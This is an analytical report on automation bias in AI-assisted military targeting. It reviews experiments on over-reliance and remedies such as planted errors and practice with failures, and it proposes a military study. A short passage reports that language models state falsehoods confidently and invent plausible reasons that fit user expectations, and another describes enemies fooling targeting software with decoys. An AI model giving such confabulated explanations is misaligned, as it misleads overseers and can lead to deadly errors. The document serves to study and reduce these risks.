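In the attentional model, people check more after they notice a failure, but armies often cannot confirm what they hit. Suppose 10% of the targets an analyst approves are mistakes, and the army later finds out the truth about one target in 20. After 200 approvals, she has made 20 mistakes and can expect to hear about one. If she takes silence to mean success, her record looks 99.5% correct. She also sees every false flag she catches, which may make her think her checks are working.

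An enemy can use decoys to produce so many false alarms that a crew stops believing the real ones. It can also use camouflage so that the software raises no alarm and the crew assumes it is safe. An enemy who learns what deceives a system can repeat the trick when it will do the most harm. Forces also hide their most valuable equipment, so software has few examples from which to learn to recognise it. Probasco and colleagues think that traditional intelligence analysis is often more useful in such cases, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

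Conditions also come to differ from those the software was trained on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from above. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also note that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A retailer can discover such a failure by comparing forecasts with sales. An army that rarely confirms its results has no such check, so its analysts may keep trusting a system after it has become unreliable.

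Even a reviewer with plenty of time may see only what the system she is checking has selected. Dorsey and Bo argue that decision-support systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, so one product can affect each stage. If a harmless truck has a 10% chance of looking like a launcher in any one image, and software searches 20 independent images of it, the chance that at least one looks like a launcher is 88%. A reviewer shown only the most suspicious image would therefore see apparent evidence of a launcher for most harmless trucks. More time with that image would not help her much. She would need the other 19 images, or a source that the software had not chosen.

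### Learned models and language models

Users can learn the rule that triggers a fixed alarm, but a model trained on thousands of images applies no such rule, and its users may be unable to tell which features led it to label a vehicle. An update may also change where the model fails, so what users know about the old version could mislead them about the new one.

Large language models make the machine's limits harder to see. Probasco and colleagues describe early military products that their makers presented as a "battle buddy", able to identify units, search literature, analyse intelligence, suggest courses of action and send commands to uncrewed vehicles. Doing one of these tasks well is little evidence of doing the others well, yet users put every request to the same assistant in ordinary language. Someone who has found its summaries reliable may go on to trust its plans.

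Language models can also state false things confidently and invent reasons for their recommendations. The invented reasons tend to fit what the user expects, according to research that Probasco and colleagues cite, and such explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. A hurried officer who sees only an alarm knows that she has not yet seen the evidence, but a fluent paragraph may give her the impression that someone has already checked it when nobody has. To check the paragraph she has to open the sources, which takes much longer than glancing at a gauge.

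Omission errors also become harder to notice. When an alarm is silent, an operator knows it has reported nothing. A summary of 40 intelligence reports always contains something, so a reader may not suspect that it leaves out the one report saying a building has become a clinic. She can check each sentence against its source and find no mistake. To discover the omission, she would have to read the reports themselves, which would take the time the summary was meant to save.

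## Whether training and design remedies carry over

Governments that worry about automation bias mostly call for training. In experiments, telling people to check a machine did little to stop them from following it when it was wrong. Letting them see it fail worked better, but mainly against the kind of failure they had seen. An army also needs to know whether a remedy makes soldiers check the system's advice more or only trust it less.

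### What governments ask for

The Political Declaration calls for states to train users of military AI, and the UN experts on autonomous weapons want to go further. In the December 2025 version of their draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), they ask states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The earlier wording was "detect, correct or mitigate", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Prevention is a lot to ask, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias.

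The draft would also leave out most decision support, because it covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, whereas people using Maven order the strike themselves. It is also not law. Campaigners asked for a legally binding instrument in March 2026, in Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

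The EU's AI Act has a more specific rule for civilian systems, requiring makers of high-risk AI to help the people who oversee it stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether awareness is enough, and an experiment from the 1990s gives some support to that doubt.

### Telling people to check

Skitka tested several simple remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, using a shorter version of her flight task. The automated monitor again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students knew it could make both kinds of mistake. She told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the students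 saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Students who knew they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference, and none of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

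A short lesson about commission errors cut the students' commission rate from 64% to 43%. That is a useful gain, but soon after the lesson they still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

A 1998 conference abstract on the crew research reports that training reduced omission errors rather than commission errors, but it probably has the two terms reversed. The full NASA report gives the averages for commission errors, and Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, also reported fewer commission errors and no change in omissions.

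The experiment could have missed a small benefit from a second person. With 48 crews of each kind, the difference would have been significant only if pairs averaged about 0.75 fewer errors, out of a possible six, than people working alone. But two people watching independently should have reduced errors by much more than that. If each missed 31% of the unannounced events, the average rate in the experiment, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

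Pairs may have done no better because both students tended to miss the same events, or because each watched less when someone else was watching too. If two people each missed 56% of events independently, both would miss the same event 31% of the time, so the pair would do no better than one person who missed 31% alone. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which Skitka included to represent a real co-pilot's other duties.

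Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, reported a parallel study of professional aircrews in which neither prompts to verify nor even the teaching had any effect. The crews also falsely remembered signs of an engine fire, as pilots flying alone had done. One lesson may not be enough to change habits pilots have built up over years, and soldiers who have used a system for a long time might be equally hard to retrain.

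The importance of an event was one of the best predictors of how well crews handled it. This fits the view that professionals divide their attention according to the stakes, and is mildly encouraging for decisions about strikes.

The "Verify" prompt appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt. According to CNN's sources, officials ignored similar prompts before the Minab strike. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT, by contrast, varied from one recommendation to the next, and the doctors who saw them did better. But the lights came from other AI models, and an enemy's decoy might cause errors in all of them.

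### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether trainees check an automated aid more carefully after experiencing its mistakes than after only being told it could make them. In their simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, the aid diagnosed faults such as leaks and blocked valves. Trainees who had met wrong diagnoses during practice later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training did not remove complacency altogether. It also seems not to have increased checking of the life-support system when the aid reported no fault, although the results on this point were exploratory.

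Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had some engineering students practise with a diagnostic aid that sometimes missed faults. All 23 students in the analysis had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults for about half of them. In the 100-minute test, it reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses.

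The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The students had evidently learned that the alarm could fail, but they had not become more suspicious of the diagnoses. Training military analysts only with false target labels might therefore do little to help them notice a clinic that the software has left unlabelled.

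Three faults after its first failure, the aid missed another fault, and only 22% of the warned group overlooked it. They had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from practice. Each group had only about ten people, but the results show why practice matters, since in war the first failure could kill people before anyone learns to be careful.

The largest of these experiments tested whether seeing an earlier wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow a later one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students work with the aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of these students, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

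These results partly reconcile the training studies with the 2010 review, which Manzey co-wrote. An early failure reduced the number of students who made the error from nine in 44 to two in 44, so it helped greatly but did not eliminate the bias. The review's pessimism seems right about instructions, but it is a poor reason to give up practice with failures.

How long the benefit lasts is unclear. These groups worked for at most two hours between the two failures, whereas a soldier might go months between training and a serious mistake by the software. The participants were also engineering students, and nobody in the simulation was trying to make the aid fail.

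### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked them what the other readings had shown. A test like this can distinguish a lapse of attention from a decision to discount the evidence. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

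The sample is tiny, but it suggests that making people open the evidence is not enough. A computer log could show that an officer had viewed a second image before approving a strike, even if he took in nothing from it. A better interface might require him to record what the image showed before he could approve. The students' answers give some support for this idea, since only four of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

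Asking people for a first judgement goes further, because they have to interpret the evidence before they see the machine's answer. In the timed puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, this made people less likely to accept wrong or second-best advice. A targeting staff could do the same by asking an analyst what is in each image before showing the machine's label.

Having analysts judge an image before they see the AI's answer would work for identifying objects but not for finding them, since the software is meant to search more images than people can. It could also make analysts less willing to change their minds. The doctors who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus before seeing the AI's answer often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. A first judgement may therefore protect an analyst from bad advice but also keep her from benefiting fully from good advice.

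Explanations alone are a less promising remedy, since the Israeli experiment did not show that extra detail helped participants catch mistakes. The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) examines common assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that explainable AI improves it, and considers many of them too optimistic.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Commission errors | Omission errors | Participants |
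|---|---|---|---|
| An order to verify | 3.84 to 3.31 of 6, not significant | No significant effect | Students |
| A "Verify" prompt | No significant effect | No significant effect | Students; aircrews had a similar result |
| A second person | No significant effect | No significant effect | Students; the bias also persisted in aircrews |
| Teaching about the errors | 3.84 to 2.59 of 6 | No significant effect | Students; no effect in aircrews |
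| Practice with missed alarms | Almost no difference | 80% to 18% at the first miss | Engineering students |
| An earlier wrong diagnosis | 20.4% to 4.5% | Not measured | Engineering students |
| A first judgement, under time pressure | 59% to 44%, including second-best advice | Not measured | People solving puzzles |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks and baselines differ. Practice with failures has the strongest results, but they come from one simulated plant and one group of researchers. None of these studies tested a remedy on soldiers.

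### A second reviewer

Armies often rely on a second reviewer, but the crew studies suggest that adding one helps little if both reviewers work in the same way. The problem may be worse when the second reviewer is junior. If she sees the machine's label and her superior's approval before she looks at the image, she has two reasons to agree and may face consequences for objecting.

A more promising arrangement would have the junior reviewer judge the target first, without seeing the label or anyone else's opinion. She would have a formal duty to state any disagreement, and her superior would have to answer it before approving the strike. Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to use force, similarly recommends "challenge functions" alongside education and stronger institutions. Superiors would need to protect reviewers who carry out this duty, since making pilots formally responsible did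 not reliably improve their checking in a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers.

### Independent evidence

A second reviewer is more useful if she has evidence that the software has not used. In the earlier search for rare targets, 15% of the software's flags were right (90 out of 585). Suppose staff must confirm every flag with another source, which supports 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true targets and about 50 other objects, so 62% of the remaining flags are right.

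This calculation depends on the second source making different mistakes. If it is another image of the same decoy, it might support 90% of the false flags too. The staff would then keep 81 true targets and about 446 other objects, and the share of correct flags would still be 15%. They would also have lost nine real targets and spent time on confirmation.

Even good independent evidence left too many wrong targets in the example, and collecting it may take a drone or an analyst away from other work. It is the best remedy for target development, where staff have hours and the main difficulty is often a misleading image. It would not have helped the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide, unless someone had arranged the extra source in advance.

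### Planted mistakes

An army could continue practice after training by planting known mistakes among real recommendations, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The planted mistakes would give reviewers quick feedback, which real strikes often do not, and let the army measure commission errors during normal work.

Planted mistakes could also answer Moray's objection that it makes sense to check a reliable machine only rarely. In the earlier example of a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a check took one minute but saved only 0.45 minutes on average. If an army planted ten more mistakes in every 1,000 cases and treated missing them as seriously as missing real ones, a check would be worth almost five minutes to the reviewer. Frequent checking would then make sense even though the machine was no less reliable.

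The results from the simulated plant suggest that the army would have to insert every kind of mistake it feared. For a targeting system, these might include a truck labelled as a launcher, an unlabelled clinic, an image that is years out of date and a summary that leaves out a crucial report. Someone would also have to remove every fake target before it reached a pilot or a missile battery. The risk of missing one may be acceptable in target development, but inserting false missile tracks during a real air attack would be reckless.

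### Limits on pace

The case for limiting how many targets each person reviews is mostly indirect. Time pressure increased over-reliance in the puzzle experiment, though results elsewhere were mixed, and reviewers need enough time to use any checking method. Commanders can introduce a limit immediately, unlike training, but they must then find more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

A minimum time for each target is a weaker safeguard, because time spent may not show a commander how much an operator checked. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure checked more of the necessary readings than those who had not (97% vs. 92%), but took no longer.

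Slower reviews also add risk, because an enemy launcher may fire while it waits in the queue for review. In air defence, the enemy largely determines how much time a crew has to decide. Kahn and colleagues recommend combining training, technical design and organisational processes, which makes sense partly because a remedy that suits a planning staff may be useless to a missile crew.

### When doubt goes too far

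Even a slight increase in rejected good advice can cancel out a remedy's benefit. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If teaching cut the commission error rate from 64% to 43%, as it did for Skitka's students, it would prevent about ten errors. But if it also led people to reject an additional 1.1% of the correct recommendations, it would cause about ten new ones.

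Commanders may reasonably prefer that people reject some correct recommendations rather than accept wrong ones. If commanders think striking the wrong target is ten times as bad as missing a right one, the training is worthwhile until it makes people reject about 11% more of the correct recommendations. In air defence, commanders could prefer the opposite, because rejecting a correct missile warning may kill the crew and those they protect.

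Neither Skitka nor Reichenbach and colleagues reported how often their remedies led people to reject correct advice, so their results don't show whether the remedies stayed within these limits. The risk of rejecting correct advice is greater with soldiers who already discount machines. Many of the Australian trainee officers said they lost trust after one mistake, and a course consisting mainly of AI failures could make others lose trust before they have used the system.

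The engineering students show that people can keep checking a system they trust. Their trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking almost everything even after it had recovered. An army would want its analysts to do the same. However, the students saw a green light about a minute after each correct repair, confirming that it had worked. Analysts who seldom learn what they hit would have far less chance to regain justified trust.

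## How to test whether a finding generalises

A trial of these remedies with soldiers would have to resemble their work closely enough to be relevant, yet be simple enough for researchers to tell what caused the results. The machine would also have to make enough mistakes for researchers to measure how soldiers respond to them.

Campbell and Stanley (1963, quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim's 2014 paper *External Validity*) defined external validity by asking which populations, settings, treatments and measurements a result applies to. In automation-bias research, the treatment includes both a task and a machine, so a study can differ from real use in its population, setting, task, machine or measurements.

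| | Skitka's flight task | Target development with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students | Trained analysts who have used the system for months |
| Task | Steering, reporting map points, watching gauges | Judging images and reports |
| Machine | A monitor that failed on 12 events in 100 | A model whose error rate changes with terrain and enemy tactics |
| Setting | A laboratory session of about an hour | A headquarters with superiors, deadlines and an enemy |
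| Outcome measured | Events missed, wrong instructions followed | Wrong targets approved, protected sites overlooked |

A study can match real use in one of these respects and differ in the others. The participants in the West Point experiment, for example, were future officers, but they took a short survey.

### Realism and control

Control means changing one thing and holding everything else constant, so that researchers know what caused any difference. Real work rarely allows this. In their 1998 study, the Halden researchers put realism first and deliberately let the degree of automation change along with the scenario, so Jamieson and Skraaning got ambiguous results when they reanalysed the data.

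The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar difficulty. Operators can deal with a realistic emergency in many ways, and crews that respond differently are hard to compare. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a member of the research team solved this by playing the senior operator and leading every crew through the same steps. This made the crews comparable, but it also removed one of the people whose judgement might have gone wrong.

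How much experimental control to give up for realism depends on the question. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of research on what people say they would choose, cites a suggestion that control matters more for testing a theory and realism more for finding out what regularly happens. On that view, control should take priority in an experiment on whether lapses of attention cause automation bias, and realism in a study of how many wrong targets a headquarters approves.

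### Five methods, from least to most realistic

In a vignette study, researchers describe a situation and ask people what they would do. They can show thousands of people many versions of it, including situations too dangerous to stage. But participants are usually given all the evidence, so researchers cannot tell whether they would have looked for it. That may be why Skitka found automation bias in her flight task but not in her written scenarios. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* describes checking hypothetical choices against the results of other methods and against what people do when the consequences are real.

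In a simplified task, participants might identify an aircraft or steer while watching gauges. Researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to different conditions, so these tasks are the best way to find out what makes automation bias larger or smaller. They are much less useful for estimating how often trained staff make the same mistakes, because the participants have neither an expert's skill nor habits formed over months.

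A full simulator lets experts use their skills, and it can reproduce failures that nobody would risk in a real plant or aircraft. The main drawback is the small number of crews. An unexpected failure also surprises each crew only once, so researchers cannot get more data by repeating it with the same crew.

In a military exercise with planted errors, staff work in their real organisation, under their own superiors and with their own software, for days at a time. If the organisers label a truck as a launcher, they can see whether anyone catches the error before the order to fire. To learn how the staff would have done without the software, they need a second team to handle the same material unaided. Participants also know that it is an exercise, and one exercise has room for only a few planted errors. Armies could collect more cases by recording many exercises in the same way. The NRC already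 has a database of how licensed operators perform in training scenarios, according to *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues.

Operational logs record what people did when the stakes were real, often in thousands of cases. But they rarely record whether the software was right, and without that an approval rate means little. Suppose a log shows that officers approved 98 of 100 recommendations. If the software was right 98 times, the officers may have rejected only the two mistakes. If an audit finds that it was right only 95 times, they must have approved at least three of its five mistakes, a commission error rate of at least 60%.

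Logs can also be misleading about what causes mistakes. Analysts probably spend longer on difficult targets, so slow reviews may contain more mistakes than quick ones even if taking longer always helps. Armies are also more likely to learn the truth about a strike that journalists investigate than about one in a remote area, so the confirmed cases are not a fair sample of all strikes.

### Students in place of nuclear operators

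The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced the military's problem in reverse, because much of its guidance on control rooms rests on research from aviation and defence, which may not apply to nuclear plants. Few licensed operators are available to test this, and their time is expensive, so the NRC worked with the University of Central Florida to find out whether students could take their place in some experiments.

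The students learned parts of an emergency procedure for a plant that has lost all its alternating-current power. Their three kinds of task were checking once that a valve or light was in the right state, watching a gauge and reporting changes, and finding and operating a control. The researchers simplified the control panels, shortened the long instrument codes and excluded students who did not reach the required standard in training. Former operators then did the same kinds of task on the simulator with the original panels.

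Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 former operators and found no significant difference in overall workload. Watching gauges was the most demanding task for both groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students' average workload ratings were between 30 and 40, depending on the task. The former operators' averages were 37.5 for watching gauges, 23.7 for checking and 25.0 for operating controls. The researchers concluded that students can serve as models of experts, and suggested using them in research on automation too.

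This conclusion goes further than the results. The researchers had simplified the students' work to make it about as demanding for them as the full version was for an operator. Similar ratings show that this succeeded, but not that students and operators would find the same work equally hard. The sample was also small. A simple comparison of 71 people with 18 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The operators did report significantly lower demands of some kinds, such as judging positions and quantities.

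Changing the simulator seemed to affect the results more than changing the participants. In *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) found broadly similar patterns on a touchscreen simulator and in a full-scale simulated control room with real switches, but the sizes differed. Only one of the 18 former operators on the touchscreens rated the overall workload as high, compared with 12 of the 30 in the full-scale room. Operators on the touchscreens also asked for instructions to be repeated about three times as often, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They concluded that findings from the digital simulator generalise "conditionally". The two simulators represented different plants and used different procedures, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference. Performance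 was also hard to measure in the full-scale room, so the researchers had to rely on how well operators communicated.

Some students who had worked as research assistants and had run the scenario about 30 times did better than the former operators, probably because nearly all the operators had trained at other plants. The one operator from the plant the simulator was based on did as well as these students. Those who had worked with other types of reactor sometimes mixed up colours and switch directions because their old habits no longer fitted. Military analysts who move to new software could have the same trouble.

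Experience also changed how people did the task. Some former operators waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its limit before reporting it, apparently to make sure the reading was stable. A researcher who scored only speed would have rated this caution as poor performance.

The most important limitation for automation bias is that the comparison mainly measured workload. The former operators missed 44% of the gauge changes in one role and 59% in the other, yet they rated this task as only moderately demanding. Some of these misses may have been touches that the screen did not register, since a later NRC reanalysis found that both students and operators had to try repeatedly to carry out actions. It also found that both groups rated their workload lower than physiological measures indicated. Two groups can therefore report the same workload without making the same errors, and these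 comparisons did not test whether students and operators follow wrong advice equally often.

The NRC has since used the facility to study automation. Watkins and colleagues tested software that acted only with the operator's consent against software that acted unless the operator objected. The more automated version did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios workload increased.

These experiments suggest that military researchers can use cadets or online volunteers to study tasks that people can learn in one session, and to find out which of two conditions is worse. A researcher could compare ten ways of displaying a target label with online volunteers, then test the best two with serving analysts. The volunteers' error rates would be a poor estimate of the analysts', and volunteers could not replace analysts in tasks that depend on years of looking at military equipment.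 Even serving officers may be poor substitutes if they know a different system.

### Adjusting a result for a different mix of conditions

If a laboratory and a headquarters differ only in how often certain conditions occur, simple arithmetic can correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim use the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age equally in both cities, the formula is:

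effect in the target = sum over all conditions z of (effect at z × share of z in the target)

Here z is age, and the target is New York. For automation bias, z could be workload. Suppose that people with an aid make errors in 10% of cases at low load and 40% at high load. A laboratory that tests the two equally often will report an error rate of 25%. If 80% of work in the field is at high load, the prediction for the field is:

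(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 34%

The same correction applies to people working without the aid. If they make errors in 5% of cases at low load and 30% at high load, their overall error rate is 17.5% in the laboratory and 25% in the field. The aid therefore adds 7.5 percentage points in the laboratory and 9 in the field. Most of the rise in the aided error rate, from 25% in the laboratory to 34% in the field, comes from harder work rather than a stronger effect of the aid.

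The formula requires the effect at each level of z to be the same in both places, which is reasonable to assume only if z itself is what changes the effect. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers have not recorded age and use language skill instead. New Yorkers might score differently because they are older, in which case the results need adjusting, or because they learn languages earlier, in which case the results need no adjustment. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the scores alone.

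Targets per hour could be a misleading measure of workload for military researchers. Students in a laboratory and analysts at a headquarters may both review 30 targets an hour, but the students may be fresh while the analysts have been awake for 20 hours. If tiredness causes errors, the 40% error rate measured in the laboratory will be too low for the analysts. But if the headquarters counts every vehicle in a convoy as a separate target, its workload will look higher than it is, and adjusting for that apparent difference will make the prediction worse.

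The software can also change z, in this case workload. Software that nominates more targets gives analysts more work. If high-load work made up half of the total before the software arrived and 80% afterwards, a prediction based on the old share would be 25% instead of the correct 34%. Researchers need to know the workload with the software in use, which may be impossible to learn before an army starts using it.

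### Conditions nobody has tested

Reweighting cannot supply an error rate for a condition that no experiment included. If a fifth of field work takes place while an enemy is jamming communications, and nobody has studied that condition, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 27% to 47%, even if the 34% is correct for everything else. The low figure assumes people make no errors during jamming, and the high figure assumes they get every case wrong.

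More participants in the same conditions would not narrow that range. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) show why in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, where they want to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. They use nine terms to describe how lending conditions differ, but six countries provide at most five independent comparisons. At least four combinations of those terms therefore remain unknown, however many borrowers each trial includes.

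They propose stating assumptions openly and calculating the range of effects those assumptions allow. In a military version, researchers might test analysts who have plenty of time and clear images, then analysts who have little time and poor images, and find that the commission rate is 24 percentage points higher in the second case. They want to know how much time pressure alone raises the rate when images are clear. If the effects of time pressure and poor images add up, they total 24 points, but the experiment does not show how much is due to each. If the researchers also assume that neither changes the rate by more than 20 points, time pressure must account for between 4 and 20 points.

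That range may be too wide to be useful, but it shows that the next step is to test analysts with little time and clear images. That would answer the question directly, whereas adding 1,000 participants to the original two conditions would not. The data can also expose a bad assumption. For example, the two effects add up to 24 points, so they cannot both be 10 or less.

Another 20 experiments with students would make the existing estimates for students more precise but would add little evidence about the effects of rank, danger or months of use. A single modest experiment that varied one of these among soldiers could be more useful for judging whether the findings transfer to military settings.

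### When nobody makes a mistake

Suppose eight crews face a serious failure of their software and all eight notice it. This sounds reassuring, but if the true miss rate were 31%, there would still be about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. The usual 95% upper bound is therefore about 31%. For n independent crews with no misses, the formula is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crews tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
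|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few armies could test 299 crews in a full simulator, so most may have to accept that an experiment can rule out a common weakness but not a rare one. As Wickens and colleagues argued, researchers who claim there is no effect have to show that their study could have detected one.

Comparing two groups takes even more data. The cadets and civilians in the West Point study followed wrong advice at estimated rates of about 8% and 18%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of observations needed in each group is:

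n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.08 and 0.18, this gives 174 observations per group, or about 176 with a slightly more exact version. The advice must be wrong in every observation. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, researchers who did not plant errors would need about 176,000 cases per group.

### Showing that two results are the same

People who believe that laboratory findings transfer often want to show that soldiers and students behave alike. They can use an equivalence test, which assumes that the two groups differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A non-significant difference does not show that the groups behave alike, because the study may be too small to detect a difference.

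Suppose they decide that a gap of 10 percentage points would matter. They then find that students followed 30% of wrong advice and soldiers 31%. With 20 independent decisions in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −23 to +25 points. The difference is not significant, but the groups could still differ greatly. With 400 decisions in each group, the interval runs from about −4 to +6. That lies entirely within the limit of 10 points, so the researchers can call the groups equivalent for their purpose. (They use a 90% interval because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.)

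Lin and colleagues could have tested their students and operators this way. Choosing the limit is the hard part. Ten points might be acceptable in a study of display colours, but approving an extra 10% of wrong recommendations could mean many deaths. Researchers should choose the limit before they see the results, with help from commanders and lawyers.

### Many decisions by the same person

Asking each analyst to make many decisions seems an easy way to get more data. But decisions by one person resemble one another, since a careful analyst will be careful most of the time. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by:

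1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If 20 analysts each judge 20 wrong recommendations and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. Their 400 decisions then contain about as much information as 83 independent ones. Adding more decisions soon stops helping. At this correlation, one person can never be worth more than five independent observations, so 20 people can never be worth more than 100. Analysts who share an instructor or a commander may also resemble one another, which reduces the amount of information further.

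Comparing each person's performance with and without the aid is more efficient than comparing different people, because it removes differences between careful and careless people. But repeated errors by the aid change the behaviour researchers want to measure. An analyst who meets 20 wrong recommendations in an afternoon will soon expect them, much as an early wrong diagnosis put the engineering students on their guard. Each person can experience the aid's first failure only once, so a study of first failures needs many people.

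### A decisive military study

No existing experiment combines serving operators, the software they use, known mistakes and enough time for habits to form. A study that did could settle much of the dispute about whether the findings transfer, for one kind of work. Target development is the best place to start, because researchers can run the study on recorded material, away from any weapon.

The study could recruit 180 serving analysts from several units, ideally when those units receive a new system and nobody has formed habits with it. For eight weeks, the analysts would attend two sessions a week and judge 25 cases in each, using the real interface on a separate network. They would have two minutes for some cases and eight for others, in random order, while also answering messages from a simulated headquarters. Each session would take about two hours, so the study would need about 33 hours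 from each analyst, or 6,000 hours in total.

Researchers have to know the right answer to every case. They could film real vehicles, decoys and civilian activity on training ranges, and add past cases for which independent evidence shows what was there. They would prepare three versions of each difficult case, one in which the AI gives correct advice, one in which it fails and one without AI. Different analysts would see different versions of the same case, so that researchers would not mistake the difficulty of an image for an effect of the AI.

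Analysts would have the software in 12 of the 16 sessions and work without it in the other four. For half of the analysts, the software would fail in 15 of the 300 aided cases (5%). Eight of these failures would be wrong labels. In the other seven, the software would label everything in the scene except the one thing that mattered, such as a launcher or a clinic. If an audit showed that the fielded system failed at a different rate, the researchers should use that rate instead.

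The other half would see only correct advice until the sixth week, after nearly 190 aided cases. Comparing how they respond to their first incorrect advice with how the other group responded to incorrect advice in the first week would show whether a long run of correct advice makes analysts less careful. With 90 people in each group, the study could reliably distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 40%, but reliably distinguishing 8% from 18% would take almost twice as many people.

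The comparison of deadlines would be stronger. In the group with failures throughout, 90 analysts would each see four wrong labels at each deadline, giving 360 observations per deadline. If the correlation within each person is 0.2, these are equivalent to about 225 independent observations, more than the 176 needed to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 18%.

The researchers would count commission errors, omission errors, rejections of correct advice and total errors. They would record which evidence each analyst opened and sometimes ask afterwards what that evidence had shown. They should also ask this after ordinary cases, so that the question doesn't reveal a planted failure. A smaller group could receive the same advice under a human colleague's name to test whether any distrust was specific to machines.

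Supporters of each view should write down their predictions before the study begins. If the older findings transfer, analysts should make more errors when the software fails than they make on the same cases without it, and this effect should be larger after the software has performed well for a long time. If expertise protects people, the effect should be much smaller among the most skilled analysts. If soldiers distrust machines, they should reject correct advice more often when it is attributed to the software than when it is attributed to a colleague. If time pressure makes over-reliance worse, wrong advice should add more errors at two minutes than at eight. The NRC supported a similar test of methods for predicting human error, in which researchers compared each method's predictions with what crews did in simulated accidents.

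The study would not test the effects of fear, because the analysts would not be under fire. Its results would also apply only to one system and one kind of work, so a separate study would be needed for an air-defence crew with a minute to decide.

### Secrecy and ethics

Armies have good reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy could exploit the failures that users overlook. They may also want to hide embarrassing results, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies. A partial solution is to have independent researchers with security clearances run the study and register their analysis plan with an outside body before it starts. They could then publish the number of cases and the error rates with and without the software, but withhold the images and the conditions in which the software failed.

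Researchers could also build an unclassified copy with public images, much as the Israeli team built a replica for its experiments. If the same analysts produced equivalent results on the copy and the secret version, scientists elsewhere could more confidently use the copy for further work. An allied army could repeat the study on its own system.

Soldiers may find it hard to say no to a study that their commander supports. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore ask for their consent, and commanders should not learn who took part or how any individual performed. Confidentiality would also improve the data, since an analyst who expects the results to affect her promotion will probably check more than usual. Researchers should tell participants at the start that the software can fail, because users would need to know this in practice, but should not reveal which cases contain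 failures. This warning need not spoil the experiment, since Skitka's students still showed automation bias after receiving one.

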